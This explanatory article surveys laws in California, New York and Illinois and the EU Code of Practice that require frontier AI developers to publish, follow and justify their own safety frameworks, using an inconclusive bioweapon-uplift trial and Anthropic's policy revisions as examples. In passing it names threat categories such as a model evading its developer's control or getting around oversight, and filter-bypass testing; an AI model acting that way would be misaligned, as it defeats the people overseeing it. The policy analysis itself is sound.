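# Legal duties to document and justify AI safety decisions

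## Safety decisions that AI developers make for themselves, and the laws that ask for reasons

Legal duties to document and justify AI safety decisions require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they judge whether a model is safe enough, to act on what they have written, and in some cases to explain the judgment. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties since 2025, and the European Union has its own version in the AI Act and an accompanying code of practice. Under the California and New York laws, the developer, not the state, sets the level of safety that a model must reach, and the legal duties apply to the record that the developer keeps, files and publishes.

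### An inconclusive test

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company recruits forty people with no laboratory background, gives twenty of them the model and twenty an ordinary search engine, and asks each to work out a procedure for growing a harmless stand-in organism. Five people in the model group succeed, compared with three in the search group. The difference is ten percentage points, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 15 points to plus 35. The result is consistent with the model giving no help and also with it more than tripling an amateur's chances. The testers also suspect that better prompting would have gotten more help from the model. The company could release the model as planned, add safeguards as if the test had shown it to be dangerous, spend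 two months on a larger trial, or keep the model in-house.

No legislature could have settled this beforehand, because it would have had to choose the test, the number of participants and the pass mark for models that did not yet exist. The right pass mark also changes from one release to the next, because it depends on how well the filters hold up against people trying to get round them, whether outsiders can download the model, and how much similar help is already online. Treating every inconclusive test as a failed one would not solve the problem, because every test of this sort is inconclusive to some degree, and someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

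A company in this position would turn first to its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. A framework normally contains thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. It pairs them with mitigations, which are safeguards such as filters on dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Frameworks increasingly also cover internal use, meaning the company's own use of a model before or without public release. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research long before any customer sees it.

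The state laws use numbers to define which developers they cover and how large a harm must be to count. California's SB 53 is the template, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the full definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. Frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties.

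The same statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that is already public in much the same form does not count.

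This definition identifies which harm the company in the example should worry about, but it attaches no probability to "material", so it doesn't help the company judge a confidence interval from minus 15 to plus 35. California's lawmakers did not expect even the computing threshold to last. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

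### Four duties

SB 53 and similar laws combine four duties that are easy to confuse: to write criteria, to follow them, to give reasons, and to tell the truth about all of this. These duties leave safety decisions with the company. A fixed technical rule, such as a limit on lead in drinking water, would settle them in advance, and a licensing system like the one for new medicines would give them to an official.

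The statute requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and internal use. The developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the statute does not require it to set them at any particular level.

The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework it wrote, which lets a state attorney general enforce a company policy. How much this duty constrains the developer depends on how specific the framework's criteria are. If the framework treats an inconclusive result as a crossed threshold, the company in the example has to add the stronger safeguards, but if it promises only to weigh all the evidence, the company can still decide whether to add them. The duty to comply therefore gives a careful lawyer a motive to keep the criteria loose.

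California's SB 53 requires a "justification" only when a large developer materially changes its framework or when a developer redacts part of a published document. For a release, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. The statute does not expressly require the developer to explain why those results were good enough, though a reader may be able to work out the reason from the summary and the framework together. The EU Code, by contrast, requires the Model Report to justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable.

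The duty of truthfulness is the broadest of the four because part of it applies to every frontier developer. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. In the example, the company could not announce that testing had ruled out help for amateurs, but it could probably announce that testing had found no statistically significant help. That statement is accurate, though it would reassure most readers more than it should.

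The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not require a transparency report. The framework must still cover internal use, and large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

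### From voluntary frameworks to statute

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. The California legislature later cited this history as a reason for passing SB 53. It found that frameworks were established best practice among the major developers, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

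An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required much more. State Senator Scott Wiener carried it through the California legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began and to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also provided for annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours and penalties tied to the cost of the computing. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard a court could have applied to the release itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do. An expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, set out to develop one.

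The group's answer was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which appeared in June 2025 and rests its principles on what it calls an ethos of "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, spell out the reasoning. Governments face a dilemma, because rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. The companies hold most of the technical knowledge. So the law lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check what they claim. On this view disclosure is partly a way of finding out what a later, stricter law should contain. (Several of the writers have since moved to posts with a stake in the result, one of them to the Office of Emergency Services and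 another to Anthropic.)

SB 53 follows the trusting half of that formula more fully than the verifying half. It passed without the shutdown requirement, the pre-training duties, the annual audit or any equivalent of the unreasonable-risk standard. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the law sets no minimum for that use. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

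New York followed California a few months later. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, barred the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amending act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text, including the ban on unreasonable risk, and replaced it with a close copy of SB 53. In both states, the legislature passed a rule about which models a company may release, and the governor's intervention led to a law about what the company must write down.

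New York's framework duties cover the same ten subjects as California's, but the wording differs. A developer in California must describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the text that the New York State Senate publishes requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless calls the two states' framework duties identical. A regulator who wanted more than generalities would have a somewhat stronger legal basis in New York, at least until a court reads the two phrases as equivalent.

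### The three main instruments

The table sets the two state laws beside the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force 1 January 2026 | Amended March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Who is bound | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations), with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
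| Which risks | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, same definition | Systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others the provider identifies |
| Which documents | Published framework and transparency reports; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report for each model, serious-incident reports |
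| Which authority | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | AI Office of the European Commission |

In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. Although this requirement resembles a license, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and contains nothing about whether a model is safe. The developer renews it every two years or when the facts change. The new office's power to make rules may matter more, because California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power over what goes into a framework.

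The EU's AI Act addresses "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the two state laws, it doesn't define this harm by a number of deaths or a dollar amount. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk starting at a tenth of the American computing threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue, so it can cover smaller companies. Developers send their main documents to the AI Office, whereas the state laws require them to publish theirs.

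The Code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the Code spells out one way to meet them. A provider that signs and follows the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. The Commission's powers to enforce this part of the Act began on 2 August 2026.

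Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still explain to the Commission how it manages systemic risk, though it does not have to produce the specific documents the Code requires.

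### Illinois and the attempts at federal override

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, strengthens internal channels for employees to report concerns, and bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules. Its main addition is a mandatory independent audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no state had required one before. An audit requirement was among the parts of SB 1047 that California dropped. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,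 these developments show an emerging consensus that frontier regulation should center on published safety frameworks.

For much of the same period, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to pass such a statute for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the administration's attempts to use other means since then. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 a White House framework asked Congress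 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that existing federal law preempts some state AI rules.

None of these is a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law this way. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the Commission's theory had led to a court ruling. State law can still change without one. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions about people, not frontier models, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

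The case for a single national rule is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns of fragmented regulation and estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The fragmentation argument is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general, because the three state laws copy one another so closely.

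The FRONTIER Act, now pending in Congress, targets the laws described here. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first version in June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of a clause that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

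In exchange, the bill would create federal duties beyond documenting and explaining safety decisions. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Both provisions would let someone other than the developer judge the safety decision itself, which the California and New York laws do not do.

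On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that changes the clause so that the federal law would override less protective state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office has not released the full text. Comparing the laws will not be simple, because they would cover different companies. On the July figures, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending would be a large developer only under SB 53. The summary does not specify who would decide which law protects more. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to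 reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will then control.

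## Writing the criteria in advance and changing them later

The company with the inconclusive biology test wrote the rules in its safety framework and can change them. How far such rules constrain a decision depends on what companies include in their frameworks and how easily they can remove it.

### Ten subjects and no minimum

SB 53's framework duty is now part of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects:

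1. **Standards:** working national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework. The section names no particular standard.
2. **Thresholds:** defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. There may be several tiers, but one is enough.
3. **Mitigations:** applying safeguards in light of those assessments. No safeguard is compulsory.
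4. **Review before a decision:** checking the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". The developer chooses who checks and what finding would stop it.
5. **Third parties:** using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards.
6. **Updates:** revisiting the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. **Security:** protecting unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. The section sets no level of protection.
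8. **Incidents:** identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. **Internal governance:** making sure that the company carries out these processes.
10. **Internal use:** managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer is only required to describe its approach to each item. Saying that it brings in outside evaluators whenever it considers this useful would meet that requirement for the fifth item, and saying that it never does so arguably would too.

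The second item refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, and the fourth to a review that forms part of the decision to deploy, so a framework with neither would be hard to defend. The law also defines a framework as documented technical and organizational protocols, so a page of principles would not qualify. Beyond that, the developer chooses how strict to be. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

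John Bailey defends this choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. A 2025 statute that named a particular biology test might now require companies to run a test that every new model passes.

The words "comply with" turn these descriptions into obligations. If a company promises in its framework to get an outside biology assessment before every release, it breaks the law by skipping one, while a competitor that made no such promise can lawfully release without it. New York's statute explicitly lists a developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" among the violations for which the attorney general can sue.

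*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is stronger for a promise to examine test results closely, which almost nobody outside the company can check, than for a promise to publish a document on time, which anyone can check.

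New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires these descriptions "in detail" but sets no minimum standard either. The findings in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but a detailed account of a lax practice would satisfy the statute.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) goes beyond both states' laws by setting conditions for the criteria and tying the decision to them. Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still fall short of the commitment because the framework has fallen behind the field. Neither state law has an equivalent requirement.

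Commitment 4 covers how a signatory company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk it has identified, the company normally defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The company therefore has to write part of its rule before a model that would trigger that part exists, when no release date depends on it. The company must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

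It then applies the criteria with a safety margin. The Code requires this margin to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation", where tests fail to draw out everything a model can do. The testers in the biology example suspected this problem. Under the Code, their company could not rely on the ten-point difference alone. It would have to state how much it allowed for better prompting and for safeguards that users might defeat.

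Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. SB 53 has no such rule, so a California developer's framework could provide that management will consider the assessment before deciding whether to proceed.

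The Code still leaves companies considerable discretion. It does not say how much risk is acceptable, and it asks for only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. For risks outside the four it specifies, a company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit. A signatory can also wait until two weeks before it places the model on the market to confirm its framework, when it will usually have most of its test results. The requirement to include an unreached tier limits how far a company can fit the criteria to those results, but doesn't prevent it.

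For each risk with tiers, the framework must estimate when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far, and must give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. These forecasts have dates or probabilities, so they can be checked later. If a company repeatedly expects a dangerous capability in two years and develops it in six months, the AI Office will have grounds to doubt the company's other judgments.

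### Why a careful company writes vaguely

If a promise is precise, others can prove that the company broke it. Suppose the company's framework had required it to add stronger safeguards before release if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage was above 20 percentage points. In the trial the interval ran up to about 35 points, so anyone with the results can see that the rule applies. The company could try to avoid this requirement by running a larger trial. If the success rates stayed at 25% and 15%, it would need about 120 people in each group, instead of 20, to bring the upper end down to 20 points.

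If the rule had been that the company adds "appropriate" safeguards when testing indicates "significant" uplift (the extra help a model gives over other sources), the company could argue that the difference was not statistically significant. It could also concede the uplift and argue that its existing filters are appropriate. An attorney general who disagreed would have to establish what those words mean before addressing what the company did.

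A lawyer reviewing both drafts before publication would prefer the second, because the developer is liable for the gap between what it promised and what it did, and promising less is the easiest way to close that gap. The law therefore penalizes a company that makes a clear commitment and misses it once, but not one that never made a commitment.

Published thresholds differ in how far an outsider could check them. The table below draws on frameworks from three developers, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote this template to show what a framework drawing on the EU Code and SB 53 might look like.

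| Source | Threshold or criterion | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| METR, template for cyberattacks | With 50% reliability, the model solves offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours | The model, an agreed set of challenges, and timings for human experts |
| xAI, August 2025, on misuse | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The model and the list of queries |
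| Google DeepMind, September 2025, on weapons | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The company's attack scenarios and its estimates of harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026, on automated AI research | AI progress runs at twice its usual rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change | Internal records of progress, and agreement about its cause |

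xAI's criterion is the easiest to check, because an outsider with the queries could count the answers. It is not therefore the strictest. The same xAI framework accepted a model for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. That is perfectly measurable, and few people would call it demanding. A company that worries about breaching a number can pick one it is sure to meet.

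Anthropic's threshold shows that a rule can contain numbers and still be impossible for outsiders to apply. One way to meet it is for models to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate fits two such years into one, giving 9 × 9 = 81 times. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one Anthropic would have expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must then find it plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Most of the data is available only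 to Anthropic, and its own researchers might disagree about the cause.

METR's clause falls in between. A competent testing group could apply it, but would have to decide which challenges to use and how hard to work at drawing out the model's abilities. The template also ties specific measures to the threshold, including a stated level of protection against theft of the weights and identity checks for users who want the advanced cyber abilities. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. After listing when a company should run its lighter tests, the template includes a bracketed instruction to justify the chosen points. Any company can copy the criteria, but it would have to supply its own reasons for them.

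Scientific uncertainty, as well as fear of liability, can lead to vague drafting. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. That is a fair description of the science, and a rule that fixes a poor test in advance can do harm by directing attention to the wrong result. But an honest company facing real uncertainty and an evasive company with good legal advice may publish the same sentence, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell them apart.

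Some evidence suggests that specific rules are also useful inside a company. In a review of two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the detailed requirements for one of its safety levels with pushing it to build better filters for biological and chemical weapons. Its staff needed those safeguards ready before they could release certain models. This is a company's account of its own success, but the mechanism is believable, and it gives managers a reason to write precise rules if they want to win arguments with their own product teams.

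Anthropic has since put some of its most checkable promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its policy now requires it to publish but describes as containing public goals, "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a measurable standard, although Anthropic itself judged the result in its own report. Anthropic could easily have put the goal in a legally binding framework, except that missing the date might then have been a violation.

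### A legal document beside the working policy

Anthropic sets out its legal commitments and its wider safety policy in separate documents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also covers the security of model weights and incident response.

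Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) continues alongside its compliance framework. Anthropic said it would use the compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI also has two frameworks.

There are good reasons for the split. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like an existential threat or the destabilization of global systems, a far higher bar than SB 53's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a single document would have to switch between the two meanings. The company also faces several laws that cover different subjects, and a policy written to satisfy them all would be a poor guide for the engineers who have to use it.

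Keeping separate voluntary and binding documents also has legal advantages. A company can describe its ambitions in the voluntary document without making each one enforceable, and can revise that document without triggering the statutory duty to justify changes. It can limit the binding document to commitments it is confident of meeting. This is ordinary drafting practice and does not require bad faith. It follows directly from a law that penalizes companies for breaking their commitments without requiring them to make any particular ones.

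A reader who wants to know what the company will do about a dangerous model now has to compare two texts and work out which prevails. The law still covers some statements in the voluntary text, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The company could violate that rule if the RSP describes a safeguard as in place when it isn't. A plan the company later drops is a harder case, particularly if the company meant to follow it when it published it.

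A company could instead write one document for everything. METR's template does this, marking which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The "comply with" duty would then cover more of the company's actual practice. The company would also have a stronger reason to describe that practice loosely.

### Thirty days to justify a change

Both states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". This clause addresses the obvious risk that a developer could get around a binding promise by changing it shortly before breaking it.

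The clause makes that maneuver visible but does not prevent it. A company could loosen a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under the looser threshold on the tenth, and publish both the change and its reasons on the thirtieth. Until then, readers of the transparency report would compare the release with a framework that no longer applied. An attorney general might answer that the company must comply with the framework it has published, so a change has no effect until it is published. The text supports that reading but does not settle the question.

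Neither state defines "material". A company might reasonably treat a reworded paragraph as minor and a deleted threshold as material, but many changes fall between the two, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one. Neither law sets a standard for an adequate justification either. Giving a false reason would violate the ban on misleading statements, but a weak reason, such as a wish to reflect evolving best practice, would probably be accepted.

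The Code is stricter than California's SB 53 about changes on nearly every point except publication. Each update, material or not, needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. At least every twelve months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework is failing, the company must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The assessment must cover any breaches since the last one and the reasons for them, which SB 53 does not require. However, the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only as necessary, while SB 53 requires them to publish the justification for changes on their websites.

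### Anthropic's revisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy more often and more openly than the law requires, so its revisions are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a company's stated reasons. Early versions of the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that the company would apply once a model reached certain capabilities. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

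The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. SB 53 was not yet law, so no state rule required Anthropic to justify the change. A regulator today would have good grounds for calling the edit material because, though short, it changed whom the model weights were supposed to be protected from.

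The rewrite of 24 February 2026 was much larger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that under earlier versions Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 splits that commitment into safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

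The two parts differ widely in the July 2026 version. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Its own plan for the same models is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Publishing the two columns side by side is more candid, because outsiders can now see that the company's plan falls short of what it thinks the situation calls for.

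Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, some easier to test than others. It reported that the old thresholds were ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Outside experts could examine the tests and the trial. But the ambiguity does not explain the whole change, because Anthropic also reports that it had applied the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. It complained that uncertain evidence was a weak basis for persuading other companies and governments to act.

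The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and politics had turned toward competitiveness. The public record supports this for Congress. It is less clear for governments in general, since the same post lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code among the policy's successes.

The third was that no single company might be able to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its fifth security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That judgment is public, but no one can check whether the old policy would have required the impossible, because Anthropic had left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined. Any company that writes its own rules can define them so that compliance is easy. Anthropic is unusually frank in saying that it considered doing this for the undefined levels and decided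 that it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

In version 3.4, Anthropic gives the most weight to a fourth reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This argument is about what rivals would do in a situation that, in the company's words, "has not yet arisen". It may be right, but Anthropic could not prove it by publishing any document, and a competitor with worse motives could make the same argument.

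The law probably did not require any of these explanations, because Anthropic had already named a different document as its SB 53 framework. When it published that framework, Anthropic said the new law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. The rewrite two months later was public, but it removed the promise that had mattered most to many readers. If that promise had been in the binding framework, SB 53 would still have allowed Anthropic to remove it, provided it gave a justification within 30 days.

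Four more versions had appeared by 8 July, about one every five weeks. Anthropic (2026) publishes each with a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous text, so readers can check the company's summary for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists what had changed since the previous report, including the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A risk may therefore look different in the two reports because Anthropic measured it against a different threshold.

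### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's fourth reason has parallels in other companies' frameworks. Several frameworks make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, and these clauses differ mainly in how much the company must show before relying on them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can easily check the public acknowledgment. They can also roughly check the other developer's release, although they may not know what safeguards that developer has. OpenAI makes the judgment about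 overall risk itself.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser. It states that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones, and it includes no comparable list of steps. Under a law that requires compliance with the framework, such a condition could excuse many failures to follow the protocols, because some developer will always have weaker rules.

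Anthropic's current policy reverses the direction, so that a competitor's care can raise the company's stated plans but its carelessness doesn't lower them. An appendix commits Anthropic to keep to the industry-wide recommendations when it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic decides which developers are relevant and when it is confident. The earlier version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and so created a serious risk, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.4's description of the old policy as binding the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" is therefore a little too simple.

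The economic reasoning behind all three clauses is partly sound. If a rival has already put a dangerous capability on the market without safeguards, holding back an equally capable model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. It still prevents some, because a second model would give attackers another system to try, and the argument for releasing it is weaker if it is cheaper or better than the first. If each company may relax its commitments when another does, one release with weak safeguards can also lead the whole group to relax theirs, and each company can truthfully report that it followed its framework.

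A legislature could limit the damage from such clauses without banning them. It could require a company that relies on one to name the rival system, describe the safeguards it believes are missing, and publish this before relaxing its own. Others, most obviously the rival, could then dispute the company's factual claim. SB 53 requires a justification only when a company modifies its framework, so a company that invokes a clause already in the text does not have to give one.

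### How much detail to require

In a Carnegie study published in November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California must make at the start, along with which companies the rules should cover and how to sort information about incidents. They expect these early choices to shape how the state handles AI risk for years. They describe their "trust but verify" approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability, and recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

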